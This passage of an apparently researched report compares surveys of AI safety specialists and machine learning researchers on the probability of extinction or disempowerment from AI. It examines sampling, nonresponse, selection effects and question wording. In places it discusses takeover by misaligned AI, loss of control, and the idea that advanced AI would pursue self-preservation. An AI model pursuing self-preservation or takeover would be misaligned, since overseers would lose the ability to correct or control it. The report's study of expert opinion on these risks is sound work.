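The attendees also gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone has put it to use. The median year was 2033, and no one gave a year after 2045. For this group, the cut-off at 2100 probably excludes little of the risk, because every year they gave was at least half a century earlier.

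People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.25). With 59 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eighteen. Differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, so most of the disagreement must have other sources, such as how hard people think it is to control a system more capable than humans.

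Respondents rated whether the community should put fewer or more resources into each kind of risk, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". They most favoured work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize and keep power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less.

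Respondents could then choose up to three of 14 fields as most needing significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Only 15%, about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

The field's leaders were judging where extra resources would do the most good, so their ratings do not show how much they worry about misalignment. One respondent explained that their answers mainly reflected which areas seemed most neglected. A person could regard misaligned AI as the greatest danger and still think that research on it has enough money. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that respondents had also understood the rating question in two ways. Some may have voted to expand everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one cause meant less for another. With a fixed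 budget in mind, a slightly negative score is not surprising.

### Objections to the guest list

The same reader, Jan, made the most serious criticism of the survey. Jan thought the organisers had invited people partly for holding views common at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and at Trajan House, a building in Oxford that houses effective altruist organisations. Before the event, attendees received memos by prominent members of that circle, several of which urged more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". Jan estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

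One of the organisers agreed that the point about the guest list was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had mattered less than Jan supposed. The organisers recommended some memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI did well in the voting, while some of the organisers' recommendations did not. Many attendees had probably formed their views earlier, since disagreement about how the field spends its resources was one reason for running the survey. The organiser also thought many had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data on this.

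The organisers could check that last claim by comparing the dates of the responses with the date the memos went out. Without that check, the memos remain a reason to distrust the result on human takeover. They are a weaker reason to distrust the 25%, because the memos Jan objected to were about how to divide up effort.

The guest list matters more for the probability estimate. A second critic replied that the organiser had missed Jan's point, because several groups worry about existential risk without sharing the outlook of Constellation and Trajan House. The critic named MIRI, campaigners who want to pause AI, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented at the Summit. The critic suspected that each group's strongest opponents of the consensus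 were often missing.

These omissions probably push the median in different directions. MIRI's staff were the most pessimistic group in 2021, so having more of them would presumably have raised the Summit's figure. More academic machine learning researchers would presumably have lowered it, as would AI ethicists, who study AI's present harms and, as another reader remarked, seldom go to a summit on existential security. The same reader thought the guest list also made the AGI dates too early, because people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to work on its dangers.

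The second critic also objected to the word "leaders", arguing that only a few people in each group shape its thinking and that a gathering as large as the Summit averages their answers with those of many others. The organiser instead concluded from the results that the field's leaders hold a wide range of views. A quarter of the respondents answered 14% or less and a quarter answered 50% or more, which supports this conclusion. If Jan is right, the true range is even wider.

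### Since February 2026

No later poll of safety researchers on the probability of catastrophe seems to have appeared, but public interest in their views grew sharply in September 2026. That month a colleague of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of AI. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), a top researcher at the company, whom Fortune identifies as Hubinger, then gave that estimate.

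That figure caused alarm, yet it looks lower than the Summit's median. The two are hard to compare because Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans. If one takeover in four ends in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, a person would have to put the chance of takeover above 40% to put the chance of extinction through takeover above 10%.

Fortune put the figure in context with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which was four years old and covered a different population. It had few alternatives, because other recent evidence on expert opinion comes from exercises that measure something else.

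- *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement from July with 1,171 signatories at frontier AI companies. Fortune later gave the number as more than 1,300. They include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI development outruns people's ability to understand or control it, and calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. It gives no probability, and a list of signatures cannot show how many colleagues read the text and declined.
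- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts, collected by the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm over the next five years to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if business continues as usual. Catastrophic harm here means something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.
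- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is an opinion about policy.

The Delphi figures look the most like the survey answers, so they are the easiest to misuse. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion and do no lasting damage to humanity's prospects. Estimates can also vary greatly with the threshold. In the Oxford poll, the median for nuclear terrorism was 15% for a million deaths and 0.03% for extinction.

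### Whether opinion has moved

The median was 10% in 2020 and 25% in 2026, so the field appears to have grown more frightened as AI improved. A few extreme answers can't explain the difference, because at least three quarters of the 2026 Summit respondents gave 14% or more, while at least half of the 2020 respondents gave 10% or less.

The Summit's median is slightly lower than the 30% on Bensinger's misalignment question in 2021, although AI systems became much more capable in the five years between the surveys. Whether concern has risen or fallen therefore depends on which earlier survey one starts from, and no two of the surveys describe the same event.

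| Survey | What has to happen | Cause | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Oxford conference | Extinction | Superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| 2020, Clarke and colleagues | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse, war and failure to use AI well | None | 10% |
| 2021, Bensinger | Future drastically worse than it could have been | AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% |
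| 2023, Conjecture | Extinction or similar disempowerment | AI, including misuse | None | 80% |
| 2026, Summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% |

The net effect of the differences in wording between 2020 and 2026 is unknown. The 2026 question has a time limit and leaves out futures in which humanity keeps control but wastes its potential, and both changes should lower the answers. It also covers causes other than AI, and some respondents may have counted forms of disempowerment that turn out well, both of which should raise the answers.

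The median can also rise when no one changes their mind. Suppose a field has five members in 2020, who answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. By 2026 their opinions are the same, but six others have joined, with answers of 25%, 25%, 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%. The median has gone from 10% to 25%, as in the real surveys. This could easily happen in a field that attracts newcomers because AI has become alarming.

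Some individuals have changed their minds, though not all in the same direction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2019 story of gradual failure supplied two of the 2020 scenarios, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. David Dalrymple, by contrast, lowered his estimate in January 2026. Like the guests at a summit, well-known people who announce a change of mind are not a random sample.

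Measuring a trend requires asking the same question twice, either of the same people or of people chosen in the same way. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 researchers in 2020, and its question could be sent to them again to compare the new answers with the old. AI Impacts has come closer to this with machine learning researchers, asking them about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI in both 2022 and 2023. The median estimate was 5% each time.

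## Comparison with surveys of machine learning researchers

Katja Grace led AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the method, describes the 2024 results as "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared, so the newest figures date from October 2023.

### Inviting everyone who had published

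The safety surveys chose whom to contact from lists of organisations or guests that somebody had to draw up, while AI Impacts used publication records. It collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded. The 15% response rate is lower than the 56% of the 2020 safety survey and the 38% of the 2021 one, but nobody had to judge who counted as an expert.

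*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the survey invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team hoped this would keep people's views on catastrophe from affecting whether they took part. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The team had first offered the money to a random 5% of the addresses and not to another 5%, and the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate. The team also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

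To keep the questionnaire short, the team put most questions to only a random subset of participants, so these questions have few responses. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, though some readers have taken the small numbers as a sign that most people skipped them.

### Four questions about catastrophe

All participants considered the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed that it would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

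Each participant also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added a 100-year limit. The third asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

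| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, from loss of control, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The last question received higher answers than the general one, although it should have received lower ones, because loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different random groups answered the two questions, but chance would produce a gap of this size between the means less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Perhaps naming a specific mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. At Conjecture, where the same people answered both questions, the broader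 one received the higher answers.

In the question about five outcomes, the mean probability for "extremely bad" was only 9%. One would expect higher answers than to the general question, because this one assumes that the technology arrives and "extremely bad" could include things other than extinction and disempowerment. A difference in respondents cannot explain the low mean, because nearly everyone answered both types of question. People may give the worst outcome less probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone.

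The time limit mattered less. The mean estimate for the next 100 years was about nine tenths of the mean estimate with no limit, which suggests that machine learning researchers expect most of the risk to come in that period.

Opinion again varied widely around the averages. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points on the general question and 29 on the loss-of-control question. About 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that one participant in ten gave such an outcome at least a 25% chance. That group of about 270 people is larger than the 2020, 2021 and 2026 safety surveys' respondents combined, although some of the 270 may themselves work on safety.

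Researchers expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner in 2023 than in 2022, but their mean estimates of the risk did not rise much. The year by which they gave it an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean answer to the general question went from 15.7% to 16.2%, the mean for loss of control from 20.5% to 19.4%, and the mean for an extremely bad outcome from 14% to 9%.

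### Whether worried people were likelier to respond

With a 15% response rate, researchers who were worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts checked for this bias in several ways.

The team compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average recipient, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These imbalances matter only if the underrepresented groups hold different opinions. Academics and people in industry had the same 5% median on the extinction questions. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe, so more answers from them would have raised the figures. Women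 expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, but only about one recipient in ten was a woman.

Of participants who had worked in their field for 20 years or more, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants.

The most informative check for self-selection uses a question about how much participants had previously thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since people who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it. Participants who answered "very little" or "a little" had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the full sample. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. The overall median therefore does not depend on safety enthusiasts joining the survey in large numbers, and only 10.3% of participants chose "a great deal".

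This check can't detect people who didn't take part because they think such questions are silly. Some may have left after seeing the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything, although extinction wasn't mentioned until the third page. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems.

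A modest difference of opinion between respondents and nonrespondents could move the median. Among respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. An earlier survey also suggests the median may be sensitive. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the same choice of outcomes to authors from two of the conferences, and the median for "extremely bad" among their 524 respondents was 2%. But neither result supports the idea that the typical machine learning researcher thinks the risk is zero.

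### Objections to asking about extinction

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reports a different objection, that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. It also connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement whose critics say its interest in speculative futures distracts people from AI's existing harms, such as discrimination and privacy violations.

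AI Impacts points out that half of the participants answered questions about everyday risks, including misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. It also compares different wordings of the risk question to test how much phrasing matters. As in 2016, the dates participants gave for future milestones depended heavily on whether a question fixed the probability or the year. An even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when the question fixed the probability and 34 when it fixed the year. By comparison, the risk questions' medians of 5% and 10% are fairly consistent. But all four risk questions mention extinction, so comparing them cannot show how participants would have answered without that prompt.

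Grace also considers whether people write 5% when they mean something far smaller, as the experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests. She thinks that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. That is plausible, but members of the public in that experiment first gave a median answer of 2%. Her stronger argument is that people who think more about AI risk give higher estimates, even though they have presumably come across more examples of tiny probabilities.

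Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the survey. In response to the concern that this could bias the results, Grace says that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to participants. She argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if the goal were a biased result. Anyone can examine the questions and the anonymised data.

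The complaint about distraction is about what the public should discuss, so it could be justified even if every estimate were accurate. The survey gives some idea of the researchers' views on this. When asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserve over the next 30 years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share for any of the 11. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

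### An open question about worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% gave priority to existential risks.

The team also asked whether AI has more benefits than risks. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the 4,260 respondents thought it does, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% thought the risks greater. They responded in the summer of 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

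O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe hide the uncertainty and variety that are normal in science. They found that researchers and the public rank the risks of AI in surprisingly similar ways, and conclude that researchers are more "normal" than their public image suggests. Responsible AI UK went further, asking in its headline whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answering "our survey suggests not".

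That conclusion does not follow, because the open question records only each respondent's top worry, and a danger that everybody ranked second would never be mentioned. Suppose Ben, a machine learning researcher, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will flood the internet with convincing lies within a few years. He may well answer "misinformation" to the open question and then, without contradicting himself, be among the half of participants in the AI Impacts survey who answer 5% or more.

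Ben's answers follow the pattern AI Impacts found, with widespread concern about misinformation alongside a 5% median estimate for extinction. Even attendees of the 2026 Summit, whose median estimate of existential risk was 25%, seldom chose technical safety research when they could name three fields most in need of more resources. Because that question made people choose, it doesn't measure how seriously they took the fields they left out.

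The 3% figure still shows that existential risk is not foremost in most AI researchers' minds, although a median of 5% might suggest otherwise. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the written answers. Someone who wrote "losing control" might have meant the end of humanity or a bank whose staff no longer understand its software.

Neither survey got responses from most of the people it targeted. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, and criticises the team for choosing the population in a way that outsiders cannot check and for excluding about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is a rival, and a low response rate does not show which way a result is biased. But AI Impacts did more in its own survey to check whether the respondents were typical.

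### How much researchers know about the arguments

Machine learning researchers may give lower estimates than safety researchers because they have heard fewer of the arguments. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Even so, 78% of all participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

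Knowledge and concern may be linked because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry go and read the arguments. AI Impacts says that either could explain the higher estimates from its respondents who had thought a lot about the subject. A better test would be to give randomly chosen researchers the arguments and the best objections to them, then compare their estimates with those of the other researchers.

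Researchers unfamiliar with the vocabulary of AI safety do not always reject its arguments. In 2023, AI Impacts gave its survey participants a summary of Stuart Russell's warning that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

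### Older polls and forecasters

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013, before AI Impacts began its series. It covered four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The typical respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. Respondents also put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three. This is much higher than any later median for machine learning researchers, but "bad" includes many outcomes less severe than a catastrophe. The first two groups had also chosen to attend meetings about the subject, so the overall figure cannot represent AI researchers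 in general.

In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked forecasters and experts for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, had a median of 0.38%. The two expert groups gave similar estimates, at least for literal extinction, and both groups were small enough that the difference could easily be due to chance.

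### The two communities side by side

The table lists the main surveys that asked for a probability. Surveys of people concerned with AI safety or existential risk come first, followed by surveys of AI researchers in general. "Extinction or disempowerment" means human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The table omits the UCL survey because it has no probability.

| Date | Group | Invited | Answered | Event and time limit | Median | Mean |
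|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Oxford conference participants | not reported | not reported | Extinction through superintelligent AI, by 2100 | 5% | – |
| Aug 2020 | Safety and governance researchers | 135 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, no limit | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | Long-term AI risk researchers | about 117 | 44 | Future drastically worse through too little safety research, no limit | 20% | 30% |
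| May 2021 | The same people | about 117 | 44 | Future drastically worse through misaligned AI, no limit | 30% | 40% |
| 2022 | Existential risk specialists | not reported | 15 | Extinction through AI, by 2100 | 4.75% | – |
| Apr 2023 | Conjecture staff | not reported | 23 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, no limit | 70% | 59% |
| Apr 2023 | The same people | not reported | 23 | Extinction or disempowerment through AI, no limit | 80% | 71% |
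| Feb 2026 | Summit attendees | not reported | 59 published | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 2,652 | 524 | Extremely bad outcome of advanced AI, no limit | 2% | – |
| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | about 4,300 | 149 | Extinction or disempowerment through AI, no limit | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | The same survey | about 4,300 | 162 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, no limit | 10% | 20.5% |
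| Oct 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment through AI, no limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Oct 2023 | The same survey | 18,459 | 655 | Extinction or disempowerment through AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Oct 2023 | The same survey | 18,459 | 661 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, no limit | 10% | 19.4% |

Few pairs of rows describe the same event. Conjecture's questions are the closest match to those put to machine learning researchers. Because the wording is so similar and both surveys took place in the same year, the gap between medians of 70% and 10% for loss of control must come mainly from differences between the respondents. But Conjecture is one company with a pessimistic founder, so the comparison is little evidence about safety researchers elsewhere.

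A better comparison for the field is between the 2026 Summit and the AI Impacts question with a limit of 100 years, since both concern extinction or disempowerment within roughly a century. The Summit's median was 25%, against 5% for AI Impacts, and its mean was 34%, against 14.4%. Some of the gap is because the Summit's question also covered causes other than AI. The dates matter too, since the Summit attendees answered more than two years later, after rapid progress in AI.

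The two communities' estimates are much closer in the 2020 survey. Its median of 10% equals the highest median among machine learning researchers, which was for the question about loss of control. The means differ more, at 23% for the 2020 survey and 19.4% for the machine learning researchers. The AI Impacts question about AI in general, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, is a fairer match for the 2020 question, which included misuse and war. This comparison probably still overstates the disagreement, because the 2020 definition of a catastrophe also included futures in which humanity survives and stays in control but achieves far less than it could.

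Bensinger's misalignment question and the loss-of-control question concern similar causes, but their median answers are 30% and 10% respectively. The difference is clearest in the share of low answers. Of the 43 respondents who gave a single number in Bensinger's 2021 survey, only 4 (about 9%) answered below 10%, compared with 49% of the machine learning researchers. Part of the difference may come from Bensinger's phrase "drastically less", which covers milder outcomes than disempowerment.

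The size of the gap between the communities therefore depends heavily on which safety survey one uses. Machine learning researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%. This is nearly the same as the median in the 2020 survey, which deliberately sampled people who had formed their own views, and well below those in the 2021 and 2026 surveys. If familiarity were the main cause of high estimates, these researchers should have come closer to the later safety surveys. The result fits better with the idea that people with high estimates are more likely to join the safety community, or that its members influence one another. However, AI Impacts asked only how much these researchers had thought about the subject, so it is unknown how many had encountered the detailed arguments.

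In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the self-selected Harvard audience answered a close copy of the AI Impacts general question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the figure for machine learning researchers.

The figures for machine learning researchers may also be out of date. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% preferred a slower rate while 38% preferred a faster one. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results do not measure a trend, because the first question was about optimism and the second about policy. But if opinion has shifted that far, the 5% median from 2023 may understate what machine learning researchers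 now believe, and some of the gap with the 2026 Summit would be due to the surveys' different dates.

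## Who answers, and how far the answers can be trusted

Every median in that comparison describes only the people who answered, though readers usually take it to describe everyone the organisers meant to survey. Bensinger's 2021 survey went to about 117 people, and 73 did not reply.

### What the missing answers could hide

Because 73 of the 117 people did not reply, the median for the whole group could be anything from 0 to 100% without some assumption about their views. The nonrespondents are more than half the group, so the median would be close to zero if they all thought the risk was close to zero, and almost 100% if they all thought catastrophe almost certain.

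The 2020 survey does a little better, because 75 of 135 people replied. Limits can be placed on the whole group's median only when more than half of those invited reply. The median of 135 answers is the 68th lowest. If the 60 nonrespondents would all have answered lower than everyone who replied, the group's median would be the 8th lowest of the 75 answers. If they would all have answered higher, it would be the 68th lowest. The group's median must lie between those two answers, provided that everyone who took part gave an overall probability. That range is wide, leaving out only seven answers at each end. The individual answers are private, so outsiders can't convert these limits into percentages.

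It is easier to set limits on a share than on a median. In 2023 Bensinger wrote that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations had given double-digit probabilities on his misalignment question. The figure comes from 40 of the 44 respondents, including one who gave a range starting at 10%, so it describes only the researchers who replied. His list also left out FHI, the employer respondents named most often. The table shows how the share among all 117 people depends on how the 73 who did not reply would have answered.

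| Nonrespondents who would have answered 10% or more | Share of all 117 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 19 of 73 | 50% |
| 37 of 73 | 66% |
| 66 of 73, about the same share as among respondents | 91% |
| All 73 | 97% |

The claim that at least half of the people invited would have answered 10% or more is much safer than the 91% figure, because it needs only 19 of the 73 who did not respond to share that view. If, in addition, at least 29 of the 73 would have answered 50% or less, the median for everyone invited must lie between 10% and 50%. Both assumptions seem mild, but they are about people who gave no answer.

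To get back to exactly 91%, one has to assume that nonrespondents hold the same opinions as respondents. Bensinger's main evidence on this is that people who received the survey late, with about ten days to reply, were nearly as likely to respond as people who had three weeks. The deadline therefore probably did not shut out many busy researchers. But this is not evidence about nonrespondents' opinions, since sceptics could have ignored the survey at the same rate throughout. Comparing the answers of people who replied at once with those of people who took longer would be more useful, because reluctant respondents may resemble nonrespondents. Only Bensinger can do this, because he shuffled the rows of the spreadsheet before publishing it.

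Bensinger checked whether his own colleagues were overrepresented and found an excess of only about one person. Two signs suggest that worried people may have replied more readily. Respondents who gave high probabilities left substantial comments much more often than the others, which Bensinger noticed but could not explain. People with a lot to say are presumably also more likely to fill in a survey. The 2020 survey also had a higher response rate and a lower median than Bensinger's, but this is weak evidence because the two surveys differed in many other ways. AI Impacts compared its respondents with nonrespondents in some detail, but the safety surveys have published nothing as thorough.

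### Joining the field because of worry

Even if everyone replied, the answers would come only from people who had chosen this line of work. A critic of Bensinger's on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the 91% figure to the fact that most specialists in philosophy of religion are theists, which does not mean that most philosophers are.

An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 graduates consider a career in AI safety. 600 put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 50%, and each joins the field with a probability equal to their own estimate. About 6 people join from the first group, 30 from the second and 50 from the third. The median estimate is 1% among all the graduates but 50% among those who join, although nobody has changed their mind.

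People do reason this way. Gowers describes how, when Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in 2026, he announced that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of this by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation appeals only to someone who already thinks the risk is well above 0.1%.

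Specialists may also know the most about a question because they have studied it longest. The graduates who answered 1% may never have met the strongest arguments. If so, the field's median could be nearer the truth than theirs. The suspicion about philosophers of religion is that most had faith before they studied the subject. If most had started as atheists and been converted by the arguments, their theism would be much better evidence that God exists. Likewise, it matters what AI safety researchers believed before they entered the field. The 2020 survey came closest to asking this, but only about the "Superintelligence" scenario, not the overall risk.

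Gowers is unusual because he was not very worried when he came to the subject. He joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how concerned he should be. After reading more, he takes the risk more seriously, but he is too uncertain to recommend any particular position. Estimates from a few dozen people like him, recorded before and after they read further, would be better evidence about the arguments than another survey of people who are already convinced.

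### Pressure to answer low or high

People who answer may lower their estimates for fear of sounding alarmist. Bensinger thought intellectuals tend to treat a safe and stable world as the default view, so people with a very different view expect to have to explain themselves and may not want the trouble. People may also lower their estimates unconsciously. One researcher who had answered the 2020 survey later talked about AI timelines with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities. After two such conversations, the researcher noticed having unintentionally given lower figures than usual.

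The wish to justify one's work, by contrast, pushes estimates up. Michael Aird, who had expected lower results in 2021, considered whether he was simply defending his prediction. He pointed out that he also had a motive to prefer high figures, since they made his own work on AI seem more important. This motive may be weaker than it looks, because even a 1% risk of extinction would justify a career spent reducing it. Several people who give far lower estimates than safety researchers agree that even a small risk of extinction is serious.

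Shendruk suspects a commercial motive, arguing that talk of extinction benefits people in the AI industry by drawing attention away from the harm their products are doing now. That might explain why a chief executive quotes a number in an interview, but it is a poor explanation for answers to anonymous surveys. In 2021, respondents who named OpenAI, the only commercial AI developer anyone named, gave lower answers on average than those who named any other employer.

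Much of the pressure on respondents probably comes from colleagues, and its direction depends on where they work. Someone at MIRI who put the risk at 3% would stand out, and so would a machine learning professor who put it at 80%. If answers drift towards colleagues' views, they will be too similar within organisations and too different between them. The 2021 answers from MIRI and OpenAI did not overlap, which fits this explanation. Organisations hiring people who already agree, or colleagues honestly persuading each other, could explain it equally well.

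### Whether the answers are beliefs

Bensinger cited the 91% figure alongside AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which 48% of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. He argued that these researchers' public concern was "wildly out of step" with such numbers. He thought that few of them were confident all would go well, and that the rest had not thought about it much, were waiting for an unmistakable warning, or pictured future AI as much like today's.

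He also thought they confused cautious predictions with cautious decisions, and used an example Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2001. An accountant cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes that half as many cars as expected will cross, while an engineer cautiously designing the bridge assumes ten times as many, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. By this analogy, a researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects is being cautious like the accountant when the situation calls for the engineer's kind of caution.

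The critic who brought up philosophers of religion explained the researchers' calm differently. In this view, many machine learning researchers distrust abstract arguments with little data behind them and don't seriously consider extinction by AI. They will write down a probability if a survey asks for one, but it doesn't reflect what they believe, so their calm is consistent with their real opinions.

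The machine learning researchers' higher answers to the narrower question about loss of control give some support to the objection that survey answers are not beliefs. The objection is less convincing for safety researchers, some of whom had considered the question for years and hardly changed their estimates. The best reply in Bensinger's defense is that someone who cannot say whether the chance is 2% or 20% still has no good reason to act as if it were zero. This reply defends his conclusion, but if the answers are not beliefs, he cannot use 48% or 91% to show what researchers believe.

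Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted answering the AI Impacts survey because it asked about human extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. Specifying mechanisms might not have satisfied him. The 2020 safety survey described five mechanisms, and its respondents still disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers.

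Shendruk goes further and thinks no such number can be worth anything. She calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining many experts' hunches only produces another hunch. She also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people forecasting extinction by AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their guesses more credible than anyone else's.

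Forecasters can at least be tested on questions that have since been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about short-term events as well as extinction. By the time of the institute's follow-up report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The results contradict Shendruk on two points. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than educated members of the public, and the group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual, so combining forecasts did help.

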